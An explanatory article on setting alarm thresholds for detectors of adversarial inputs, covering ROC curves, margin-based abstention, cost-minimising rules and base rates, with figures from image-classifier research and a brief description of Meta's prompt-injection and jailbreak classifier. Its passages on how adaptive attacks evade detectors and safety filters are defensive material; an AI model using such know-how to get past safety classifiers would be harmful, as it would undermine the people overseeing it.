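# Choosing alarm thresholds for classifiers under attack: false alarms and missed adversarial inputs

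## Scores, thresholds and the two errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or chatbot requests into harmful and harmless. Some classifiers face people who profit from a wrong answer, such as a spammer who wants an advertisement to reach the inbox or a thief who wants a forged login accepted. Operators of these systems often add an alarm for inputs that look like attacks, and they have to decide how suspicious an input must look to set it off. A more sensitive alarm catches more attacks but also stops more people who did nothing wrong. Unless the detector can separate attacks from harmless inputs perfectly, no setting avoids both false alarms and missed attacks, so the operator has to choose how many of each to accept.

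### How a score becomes a decision

Nearly every classifier computes a number, called the score, before it gives an answer. In the simplest security systems, the score is a count. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, use the example of an attacker who tries to get into a server by guessing passwords. The score is the number of login attempts per second, and the defender picks the threshold, which is the score at which a person will inspect the incident. If she sets it too high, the attacker has a good chance of getting in, but if she sets it too low, she spends her time on users who forgot their password.

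A neural network takes more steps to compute its score. An image classifier with three classes might produce raw outputs of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for frog. A standard formula, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each output and divides by the total, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier answers "cat" because 0.66 is the largest. These scores add up to one, but they are not necessarily reliable probabilities, since a network can give a wrong answer a score of 0.99. If someone gradually changes the picture, the score for dog can eventually exceed the score for cat. The inputs at which the answer changes make up the decision boundary.

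An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered or written so that the classifier gets it wrong. With images, the alteration can be too small to notice. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) attacked a network that correctly classified 92.49% of the unaltered pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step in the direction that raises the network's error, cut the network's accuracy to 25.75%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, cut it to zero.

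Attacks on language models take the form of text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a small classifier, screens a language model's prompts for two kinds of attack. Prompt injections are instructions planted in outside material, such as a web page, that the language model reads while doing another task. Jailbreaks are instructions meant to override the language model's safety features.

The network that PGD fooled every time still returned classes as usual, and an operator who sees only the answer "truck" cannot tell that the picture was an altered image of a cat. A detector therefore makes a second decision, whether to trust the classifier's answer. The detector that Yun and colleagues built monitors the network's internal layers. Small auxiliary networks, trained only on ordinary pictures, reconstruct the earlier layers' outputs from the last layer's output, and an adversarial picture tends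 to produce a few unusually large reconstruction errors. A second test transforms the picture slightly and checks whether the answer changes more than the internal changes would warrant. The detector combines the two results into one score and raises the alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

The network can be right when the detector is wrong, and vice versa, so Yun and colleagues count an ordinary picture as well handled only if the network classifies it correctly and the detector doesn't flag it. They count an attacked picture as defended if the detector flags it or the network classifies it correctly anyway.

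### Counting the errors

Suppose the operator sets this detector to flag 5% of ordinary pictures, and an attacker uses FGSM. The following counts apply the rates that Yun and colleagues measured to 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 attacked ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary pictures | 50 (false alarms) | 950 |
| 1,000 attacked pictures | 868 (detections) | 132 (misses) |

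The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags, here 86.8%, and the miss rate is the remaining 13.2%. A threshold's operating point is the false alarm rate and detection rate it produces. Many papers use "false positive rate" for the false alarm rate and "true positive rate" or "recall" for the detection rate.

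Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, write the two rates as the conditional probabilities of an alarm given no attack and given an attack. Each rate comes from its own row of the table, so neither depends on how common attacks are. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, does depend on how common attacks are, and they are usually much rarer than in the half-and-half mixture above.

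Attacks often fail to fool the classifier, which affects how inputs should be sorted into the table's rows. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which describes an early detector for adversarial images, separates attacks that fooled the classifier, attacks that did not, and legitimate inputs. Only an alarm on a legitimate input counts as a false alarm, because an alarm on a failed attack can give early warning of an attacker. Misses should also be separated by whether the attack fooled the classifier. Of the 132 attacked images that the detector in the table missed, the network misclassified only about 85. The other 47 or so still count as misses for the detector, but they did not help the attacker.

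### Drawing the curve

An operating point describes a detector's performance at only one threshold. Engineers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate to see how the detector performs at every threshold. The resulting receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is easy to build by hand.

Suppose a detector has given suspicion scores between 0 and 1 to ten inputs, five attacks and five harmless ones. We start with the threshold above every score, so the detector flags nothing and its detection rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. We then lower the threshold past one input at a time.

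| Threshold just below | Input it now flags | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | attack | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| 0.90 | attack | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| 0.80 | harmless | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.70 | attack | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.60 | attack | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.50 | harmless | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.40 | harmless | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.30 | attack | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.20 | harmless | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.10 | harmless | 5/5 | 5/5 |

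Each attack moves the curve up by a fifth, and each harmless input moves it to the right by a fifth. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then across. If a detector scored inputs at random, its curve would, on average, follow the diagonal.

The area under the curve, called AUROC or just AUC, summarizes the whole plot in one number. Here the area consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, which comes to 0.80. *RAID* (2020), a paper on another image detector, explains this number as the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image ranks above a randomly chosen normal one. The ten inputs form 25 pairs of one attack and one harmless input, and the attack has the higher score in 20 of them, which also gives 0.80.

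AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but much less useful for choosing a threshold, because it averages the detection rate over every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. That includes rates hardly anyone would accept, such as flagging 60% of harmless inputs.

### Moving along the curve and lifting it

In the example, a threshold of 0.55 catches four of the five attacks and raises one false alarm. The missed attack has a score of 0.30. There are two ways to catch it too, and they are easy to confuse.

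If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.25, the detector flags all five attacks, along with three of the five harmless inputs. That is one more detection and two more false alarms than before. The detector itself has not improved, since the new threshold is another point on the same curve.

An engineer can instead improve the detector so that the missed attack scores 0.75. At the old threshold of 0.55, the detector now catches all five attacks, still with one false alarm, and the AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88. The ROC curve rises because the order of the scores has changed. Doubling every score, or squeezing them all into a narrower range without changing their order, would change the threshold needed for the same results but leave the curve unchanged.

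Measured curves show how unevenly the first method improves detection. Against FGSM, the detector of Yun and colleagues caught 57.67% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, 86.79% at 5%, 95.42% at 10% and 99.34% at 25%. Each extra point of false alarms added about seven points of detection between 1% and 5%, but less than two between 5% and 10%. The share of ordinary pictures that the whole system handled correctly fell from 91.77% at the 1% false alarm rate to 71.66% at 25%.

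Moving the threshold helped little against AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks. Detection rose only from 88.86% at a false alarm rate of 5% to 93.87% at 50%, so an operator who flagged half of all ordinary pictures would still have missed about one attack in sixteen. Only a better detector would help much against these attacks. The comparison also shows that a curve applies only to the attacks it was measured on. An attacker who designs inputs to evade the detector can lower the curve.

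Meta lifted the curve of its prompt classifier between the first and second versions. On a private benchmark that Meta built from data it had not used in training, the first version caught 21.2% of English-language jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, and the second caught 97.5% at the same rate. Both versions have the same base model, number of parameters and running time. Meta credits the gain to a new training objective that reliably gives the highest scores to prompts resembling known attacks. This changes how the classifier ranks prompts, as in the example.

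The AUROC barely reflected this improvement, rising from 0.987 to 0.998. The first version's area was 0.013 short of perfect. At false alarm rates between 0 and 1%, it never caught more than 21.2% of attacks, so that range alone accounts for at least 0.0079 of the shortfall, or more than half. An operator with many harmless users would want to work in that range, but it is only one hundredth of the plot, so even a large improvement there adds little to the area. A buyer who saw only the two areas would have thought the versions nearly equal, so the detection rate at a stated false alarm rate is a more useful figure to ask for.

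### Which way the dial runs

Some alarms use the decision boundary instead of a separate suspicion score, because a small change could have moved an input across the boundary if it lies close to it. The detector flags every input within a band beside the boundary, and the width of that band is the alert margin. Tolerance is how near the boundary an input may come before the detector flags it, so a lower tolerance means a wider alert margin and more alerts.

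For the cat picture, the classifier scored the top class 0.42 above the runner-up. With an alert margin of 0.5, the detector flags the picture because the lead is smaller than the margin. With a more tolerant margin of 0.3, it lets the picture through.

A threshold is easy to misread without knowing what the score measures. A suspicion score raises the alarm above the threshold, so a cautious operator sets the threshold low, while a score that measures distance from the boundary raises it below the threshold, so a cautious operator sets the threshold high. Papers also differ in score direction and terminology. *GAT* (2019) treats a low detector output as a sign of attack and calls an adversarial image that gets past the detector a "false positive", the term most of the field uses for a false alarm.

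Commercial tools are no more consistent:

- Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes a filter that grades content by severity and blocks everything at or above the level the customer picks. "Low" is thus the strictest threshold, because it blocks low, medium and high severity alike.
- In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the customer sets a filter *strength*, and "High" is the strictest. It blocks content even when the classifier has only low confidence that the content is harmful.
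- Cloudflare, which sells a firewall for websites, has a rule set in which the "High" threshold means a score of 25 and the "Low" threshold a score of 60. Requests set off the alarm at or above those scores, so "High" is the lower number and produces more alarms.
- A separate attack score from Cloudflare runs the other way, with clean traffic at 81 to 99 and attacks at the bottom. The company advises against blocking everything below 50 and suggests a "more strict" value such as 20 or 15. Strict there means that the firewall blocks *less*.

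Sometimes the documentation contradicts itself. In an overview of guardrails for the newer version of its platform, Microsoft describes "Low" as flagging content of low severity and above, yet labels it the least restrictive setting. It describes "High" as flagging only the most severe content, yet labels it the most restrictive. In *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, Kumar (2025) complained on Microsoft's forum of spending four hours with a support team that recommended "High" to let more severe content through. When Kumar tried that setting, the filter blocked more content.

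Kumar's experiment is the right way to find out which end of any tool's threshold setting flags more inputs. The user runs a few inputs already known to be benign or adversarial at each end and compares how many the tool flags.

### The order of the decisions

A designer sets the threshold fairly late. The first step is to choose what the score should measure, and distance from the decision boundary is an obvious candidate. The designer then assesses the harm from a false alarm and from a miss, and estimates how often attacks occur. After that, the designer can compute a threshold from ordinary traffic and measure which attacks still get past it, including attacks by someone who knows the detector and adapts to it.

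The operator must next decide what an alarm should trigger. A system may use several thresholds, such as one that triggers a quick extra check and another that triggers a refusal. The value of an alarm sent to a driver, a pilot or a nurse also depends on whether that person still responds to it. Anthropic had to make many of these choices together for its language model Claude Fable 5, and it blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. After launch, the operator has to keep checking the thresholds because both the ordinary traffic and the attacks will change.

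## Using distance from the decision boundary as the alarm signal

An attacker who wants a picture of a cat to pass as a dog usually changes it as little as possible, so the altered picture lands just on the dog side of the decision boundary. If the classifier is reasonably robust, most ordinary pictures of dogs lie further from the boundary. This difference is the reason for using the boundary alarm introduced in the previous section, which flags any input whose distance from the boundary is at most the alert margin, γ (gamma).

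*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) studied this rule for classifiers that may abstain, or decline to answer. A medical program that abstains could ask for further tests, and a self-driving car could come to a controlled stop. The rule selects the same inputs for flagging as for abstaining, so results about one apply to the other.

### The input-space margin and the logit margin

The input-space margin is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the classifier's answer. For images, researchers mostly measure the size of a change as the largest difference in any single pixel value. If an image has a margin of 6 on the scale from 0 to 255, an attacker who can alter each pixel value by at most 5 cannot change the answer. The margin is the natural quantity for the alarm because it is in the same units as the attacker's limit.

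The distance also takes a lot of computation to measure. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can compute it exactly for large networks, and that exact methods stop being practical at around 100,000 activations (the values a network computes internally). Operators have to use approximations, which can be too high or too low.

Laidlaw and Feizi's system attacks each incoming image. If the attack flips the answer with a change smaller than γ, the margin is below γ and the system abstains. If the attack fails, the margin may still be small, because a better attack might have succeeded, so a weak attack leads to missed alarms. Certification software instead tries to prove that no change of size γ can flip the answer. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that such a proof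 can fail even for a safe input, so a system that flags everything it cannot certify will raise extra false alarms.

The logit margin is the gap between the network's two highest logits, which are its raw outputs before the softmax. For the cat picture in the previous section, the margin is 1.0. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because the network already produces the logits and the alarm only has to subtract one from the other. The drawback is that the operator cannot tell from a logit margin of 1.0 how many pixel levels an attacker would need to change the label.

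### Predicting both errors from the margins

Laidlaw and Feizi proved that an operator can use the input-space margins of ordinary inputs to predict how the alarm will perform. They give each margin a sign, positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. A correctly classified picture 6 levels from the boundary has a signed margin of +6, and a misclassified one 2 levels from the boundary has a signed margin of −2.

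Let F(t) be the share of ordinary inputs with a signed margin below t, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest change the attacker can make. The theorem is then:

- Natural error = F(γ)
- Adversarial error ≤ F(ε − γ)

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the system flags or gets wrong. Adversarial error is the share of ordinary inputs that an attacker could alter to get a wrong answer without setting off the alarm.

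An ordinary input gets a correct, unflagged answer only if it lies on the right side of the boundary and more than γ away from it, which means its signed margin exceeds γ. The formula for natural error counts every other ordinary input as an error.

The formula for adversarial error uses the fact that moving an input by some distance changes its signed margin by at most that distance. An input that starts with a signed margin of *m* has to move *m* to reach the boundary, then another γ to leave the band of width γ on the far side where the alarm still sounds. Since the attacker can move it by at most ε, the attack can work only if *m* is smaller than ε − γ.

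This is an upper bound because the region where the classifier gives a wrong answer can be a thin strip, with no point more than γ from a boundary for the attacker to use.

A one-dimensional example makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose each input is a single number, the inputs of one class follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier labels them correctly when they are above 0. The attacker can shift an input by 1.5. Each input's value is then its signed margin, and the upper bound is exact.

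| Alert margin γ | Ordinary inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged or wrong | Inputs an attacker can turn into an unflagged wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| 1.0 | 15.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 | 30.8% | 30.9% | 2.3% |

With γ = 1.0, the system flags every input between −1 and 1, which is 15.7% of the class. The attacker has to push an input below −1 but can move it by at most 1.5, so the attack can succeed only on the 6.7% of the class that starts below 0.5.

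The first half-unit of alert margin removes far more successful attacks per false alarm than the last. Raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 flags 6.1% of ordinary inputs and removes 15 percentage points of successful attacks, while raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 flags another 15.1% and removes only 4.4 points. At γ = 1.5 the alert margin equals the attacker's reach, and the remaining 2.3% are inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Where to stop depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the next section covers.

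Laidlaw and Feizi tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked pictures correctly by training it on them. Attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, and by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white on MNIST.

| Data | Alert margin | Ordinary pictures flagged | Ordinary pictures wrong and unflagged | Successful attacks |
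|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 levels | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

An alarm wide enough to stop most attacks raises few false alarms on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it has to flag about half of all ordinary pictures. The difference comes from how far ordinary pictures lie from the boundary compared with how far the attacker can move them. Laidlaw and Feizi fitted a normal distribution to the signed margins in each collection. The average margin was 0.887 for MNIST, about three times the attacker's reach of 0.3. For CIFAR-10 it was about 7.6 levels, slightly less than the attacker's reach of 8, so a typical picture is within range of an attack.

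The problem is worse without adversarial training. The previous section described a CIFAR-10 network that projected gradient descent fooled every time. Every picture that network classified correctly was within 8 levels of the boundary, so an alert margin of 8 would have flagged them all.

The fitted distribution can also be used to check the theorem. For an alert margin of 4 levels on CIFAR-10, it predicts a natural error of 36.4%, close to the measured 37.1%. The bound on adversarial error is also 36.4%, well above the measured 29.2%. At 8 levels, the bound is 23.1% and the measured adversarial error is 11.7%. Some of that gap may come from the attack Laidlaw and Feizi used, since a stronger one might succeed more often, so a cautious operator should plan with the bound.

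Before building the alarm, an operator can estimate F by running a good attack at several sizes on a sample of ordinary inputs and measuring the share that the classifier gets wrong at each size. The operator can then use this estimate to read both errors for any γ.

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a single network to learn both the classes and when to abstain, which removes the need to run an attack on every input at deployment. One version flagged 30.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, almost the same share as the margin rule with γ = 4. It classified more of them correctly (68.1% against 62.9%), but attacks on it succeeded more often (35.8% against 29.2%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned version, which was tested against six kinds of attack, while the margin rule was tested against one.

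### What abstaining can and cannot buy

The margin rule flags inputs in a band of even width beside the decision boundary. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that, for a two-class classifier with a fixed decision boundary, enlarging the flagged region to stop more attacks always makes the classifier worse for ordinary users, whatever the region's shape or location.

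Suppose the operator extends the alarm to a new region of the input space. Natural error rises because the system now flags some ordinary inputs that it used to classify correctly. Ordinary inputs that it misclassified already counted as errors, so flagging them doesn't change natural error. The alarm also catches some attacked inputs that used to produce wrong answers without being flagged, so adversarial error falls.

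The only drawback is that the classifier abstains more often. It gives no more wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and usually gives fewer. The trade-off is therefore milder than in adversarial training, where moving the boundary to resist attacks can increase errors on ordinary inputs.

The theorem does not determine how steep the trade-off is, and some regions can still give a better trade-off than others. Al Makdah and colleagues derived a condition for the best band in one dimension. Widening the band slightly at any edge should prevent the same number of successful attacks per ordinary input lost. If widening prevents more at one edge than at another, the operator should widen the band at the first and narrow it at the second. The best band can therefore be wider on one side of the boundary, for example where ordinary inputs are scarce. To use the condition, the operator needs to know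 how attacked inputs will be distributed.

Tramèr showed more generally that a robust classifier can be turned into a detector that withstands changes twice as large. Suppose a classifier withstands any change of up to ε/2 on 90% of inputs. If it flags everything within ε/2 of its decision boundary, then on at least the same 90% it classifies the original correctly and either flags or correctly classifies every version altered by up to ε. This is the margin rule with γ set to half the attacker's reach. In the one-dimensional example, γ is then 0.75, and natural and adversarial error are both 10.6%.

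The conversion also works in reverse. Tramèr showed how to turn a detector that withstands changes of up to ε into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. When the detector flags an input, the classifier searches nearby for one that the detector accepts and returns that input's label. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the construction implies that letting a system abstain at most doubles the size of attack it can withstand at a given error rate.

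Readers can use this limit to check claims about new detectors. If a CIFAR-10 detector withstands changes of 8 levels on 90% of pictures, then a classifier that withstands changes of 4 levels on 90% must be possible. The best classifier known at the time, without extra training data, managed about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Either those detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough or their tests had been too easy. Later attacks broke many of them.

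None of these definitions of adversarial error penalizes flagging an altered input. That is reasonable if the alteration is a serious attack, but an attacker could also make tiny changes just to get inputs flagged. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argue that rejecting a slightly altered input should count against the classifier when it could have answered correctly. They penalize rejecting small alterations more than large ones. A wide alert margin looks worse under this penalty because it makes the system reject many inputs whose answers the alteration did not change.

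### When the logit margin can stand in for the true distance

Running an attack on every input is too slow for many systems, so it would be useful to set the alarm on the logit margin instead. *FragileFlow* (2026) includes a short proof of one guarantee, that the answer cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the logit margin. In the worst case, the top logit falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the margin shrinks by twice that amount. For the cat picture, which has a logit margin of 1.0, the answer cannot change if every logit moves by less than 0.5.

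The guarantee covers changes in the outputs, but the attacker changes the input, so the operator needs to know how quickly the logits respond to changes in the picture. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) ties an input's safe distance to its logit margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change nearby. Suppose two pictures both have a logit margin of 1.0. If the margin can shrink by at most 0.1 per pixel level around the first, an attacker needs at least 10 levels to flip the answer. If it can shrink by 0.5 per level around the second, 2 levels might be enough.

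An alarm can work without the exact distance if the logit margin ranks inputs in the same order as their distance from the decision boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one closer to the boundary also has the smaller logit margin. They proved that the logit margin can replace the input-space margin if and only if the model is margin-consistent. For such a model, every distance ε has a logit threshold that separates the inputs within ε of the boundary from the rest.

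If logit margins rank even one pair of pictures in the wrong order of distance from the boundary, no logit threshold will match a distance cutoff that falls between the two. Say picture A is 3 levels from the boundary with a logit margin of 2, and picture B is 7 levels away with a logit margin of 1. An operator who wants to flag everything within 5 levels should flag A and pass B, but any logit threshold high enough to flag A will also flag B.

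No real network is perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 adversarially trained networks came on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each of the 10,000 test pictures, they estimated the input-space margin with an attack designed to find the smallest change that flips the answer. They then compared the two orderings using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 if every pair of pictures is in the same order and 0 if the orderings are unrelated.

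For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. A τ of 0.75 means about seven pairs in eight are in the same order. The logit margin also identified pictures within 8 levels of the boundary well, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.98. At a threshold that caught 95% of these vulnerable pictures, it also flagged 12% to 33% of the safe ones.

The remaining two networks, both trained on CIFAR-10, did much worse:

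| Network | Score used | Kendall's τ | AUROC | Safe pictures flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| DI0 | Learned score | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| XU80 | Learned score | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

XU80 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images of all the CIFAR-10 networks tested, and the third-highest under attack. So a strong classifier can have a logit margin that is nearly useless for this purpose. Both failures came from training methods designed to enlarge the input-space margin directly, but two cases are too few to tell whether that was the cause.

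The learned score in the table is a partial remedy. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's input-space margin from the classifier's internal features, using estimated margins for 5,000 training images. Estimating those margins is slow but only has to be done once, and the small network then adds little computation to each decision.

Continuing to train long after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training data can also damage consistency. The internal representations of each class tend to bunch around a single point, an effect known as neural collapse, and this can erase the differences in distance that the logit margin would otherwise reflect. An operator should therefore measure consistency on the finished model by attacking a few hundred ordinary inputs to estimate their distances from the decision boundary, then checking how closely the ranking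 by distance matches the ranking by logit margin.

A steep classifier also makes the alarm hard to tune, because a tiny change in the threshold can have a very large effect. Al Makdah and colleagues trained four digit classifiers with different limits on how fast their outputs could change, and made each abstain when its highest class probability fell below a threshold. With the loosest limit, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 extended the alarm to only a tenth of the input space, and raising it from 0.95 to 1 added the other nine tenths. With the tightest limit, the alarm region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose.

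### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can also check how closely an input resembles the training data, because an altered input can lie deep inside the region for "dog" and still look very little like the dogs in that data. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) built a well-known early detector on this idea in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. They attached a classifier to each of three layers of a network and added a final classifier that combined their outputs into a score for each class. These classifiers' scores fall as an input moves away from the training examples. The system rejected any input whose highest class score did not exceed a threshold.

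Sotgiu and colleagues set that threshold so that the system rejected 10% of unaltered pictures. As the alterations grew from very small to moderate, the system rejected more of the altered pictures, because they moved away from the training data. With larger alterations, the pictures began to resemble ordinary members of the wrong class, and the system could no longer detect them.

In the original tests, the detector did better under attack than an undefended network. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) repaired faults in the original attack, and the system's accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 3%. The false rejection rate was a sound measure of how often the system rejected ordinary inputs, but it did not show how the system would perform against attackers who adapt to the detector, which a later section covers.

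### Why ordinary inputs also have small margins

A small margin shows that a small change could flip the classifier's answer, but not that anyone has made such a change. A sloppily written 4 that looks like a 9 will lie close to a decision boundary without any tampering, and so will a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog.

Laidlaw and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results show how common such cases are. With an alert margin of 4 levels, the system flagged 30.1% of ordinary pictures. Comparing the results with and without the alarm shows that the classifier would have got slightly more than half of the flagged pictures wrong (15.9% of all pictures) and the rest right (14.2%). Preventing mistakes may be a good reason to flag them, but none of the pictures came from an attacker.

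The same problem affects the logit margin even when it works well. In the test by Ngnawé and colleagues, the most consistent CIFAR-10 network classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 51.1% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. At least 29% of the pictures were therefore correctly classified but vulnerable. A threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable pictures would have flagged nearly all of these and about 13% of the safe ones, more than a third of ordinary pictures in total. The good AUROC figures measure how well the logit margin finds vulnerable inputs, not how often it detects attacks.

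A large margin doesn't prove that an input is unaltered, either. The altered pictures that Ngnawé and colleagues produced had very small logit margins, well below the thresholds, but their attack was designed to stop as soon as the classifier's answer changed. An attacker who knows about the alarm can keep altering the input until its margin is above the threshold, if the permitted change is large enough.

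In medicine, the ordinary causes of a small margin are often easy to name. In *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) used logit margins to find fragile decisions in a system that sorts lung cancer slides into five subtypes. They list several things that push a slide towards the boundary, including differences in stains and scanners, blur, folded tissue, pen marks and more than one growth pattern on the same slide. They did not compare the logit margins with true input-space margins, so their study does not show how close those slides were to a changed answer. But a pathologist who receives a flagged slide has good reason to check for these causes before suspecting an attack.

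## Pricing false alarms and misses when attacks are rare

A false alarm on a blurred scan takes a pathologist a few minutes to check. If the alarm misses a deliberately altered slide, a patient may get the wrong treatment. To choose a threshold, the operator has to quantify the harm from each kind of error and estimate how often attacks occur.

### The cost-minimising rule

Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, C_M the cost of a miss, and π (pi) the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks. An input arrives with a certain score. If the operator flags it and it is harmless, she pays C_F. If she lets it through and it is an attack, she pays C_M. She should flag it when letting it through has the higher expected cost:

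C_M × P(attack, given the score) > C_F × P(harmless, given the score)

Before she sees the score, the odds that the input is an attack are π to 1 − π. Bayes' theorem multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among attacks than among harmless inputs. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the rule:

Flag the input if its likelihood ratio > C_F(1 − π) / (C_M π)

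If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms and one input in 100,000 is an attack, the operator should flag any input whose score is more than about ten times as common among attacks as among harmless inputs. That threshold is the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks, 99,999, divided by 10,000.

An input right at this threshold is still almost certainly harmless, because its score has raised the chance of an attack only from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of a miss costs as much as one false alarm, so flagging the input and letting it through have about the same expected cost.

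Correct decisions can cost money too. *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security* (Cárdenas, 2006) gives each of the four outcomes its own cost, including the cost of responding to a real attack. C_M is then the cost of a missed attack minus the cost of a detected one. If the alarm sounds only after the intruder has copied the files, detection prevents little harm and C_M is small, even if the attack was severe.

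### Finding the best point on the ROC curve

The same rule picks out a point on the ROC curve. The expected cost per input is:

C_F(1 − π) × false alarm rate + C_M π × miss rate

Lowering the threshold slightly reduces expected loss as long as the detection rate rises by more than C_F(1 − π)/(C_M π) for each unit increase in the false alarm rate. The best operating point is therefore where the slope of the ROC curve has fallen to this ratio.

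This is the same number as before because the slope of the curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio of the inputs at that threshold. Inputs with that score add to the detection rate in proportion to how common the score is among attacks, and to the false alarm rate in proportion to how common it is among harmless inputs. This assumes that higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios. Lisý and colleagues point out that operators routinely set thresholds this way, but the method is optimal only if attackers don't react to the threshold.

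The slope of Yun and colleagues' FGSM curve averages about 58 between false alarm rates of 0% and 1%, 7.3 between 1% and 5%, 1.7 between 5% and 10%, and 0.3 between 10% and 25%. If the base rate and the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm require a slope of 10, the 1% setting is the best of those measured. If one input in 100 were an attack and a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the required slope would be about 1, and the 10% setting would be best.

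If a miss were only 100 times as bad as a false alarm and one input in 100,000 were an attack, the required slope would be about 1,000. None of the measured settings comes close to that slope, so the operator would do better to switch the alarm off than to use any of them. Cárdenas likewise concludes that when the required slope is steeper than any part of an intrusion detector's curve, the organisation needs a better detector or cheaper ways of handling alarms.

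Cárdenas also worked through a case with real data, using a detector for buffer overflows, which are attacks that feed a program more data than it has reserved memory for. The detector flagged any program run whose buffer length exceeded a threshold. Of the 81,108 runs in the test data, 13 were attacks. Cárdenas priced a false alarm at 100 and a miss at 850.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
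|---|---|---|---|
| 773 | 3 | 0 | 2,550 |
| 399 | 0 | about 23 | about 2,300 |

The lower threshold had a slightly lower cost in the first test. The cost rule is exact, but it relies on estimated error rates, and the result did not hold on three other weeks of data. In those weeks, the cost per run at the threshold of 399 was more than twice what it had been in the first test. Ordinary programs sometimes ran with long strings, and attacks evaded detection more often. Cárdenas also chose a higher threshold by assuming in advance that both error rates would get worse, and its cost on the new data was less than half that of 399.

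### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector screens a million inputs a day, ten of which are attacks. It catches 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. On an average day it raises nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. The general formula is:

Precision = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate)

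If a detector catches nine of the ten attacks in a million inputs, half its alarms will be real only if it raises no more than nine false alarms among the 999,990 harmless inputs, a false alarm rate of about 0.0009%. As a rule of thumb, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the base rate of attacks for half the alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, catching all ten attacks would barely help, since only ten of the 1,010 alarms would be real.

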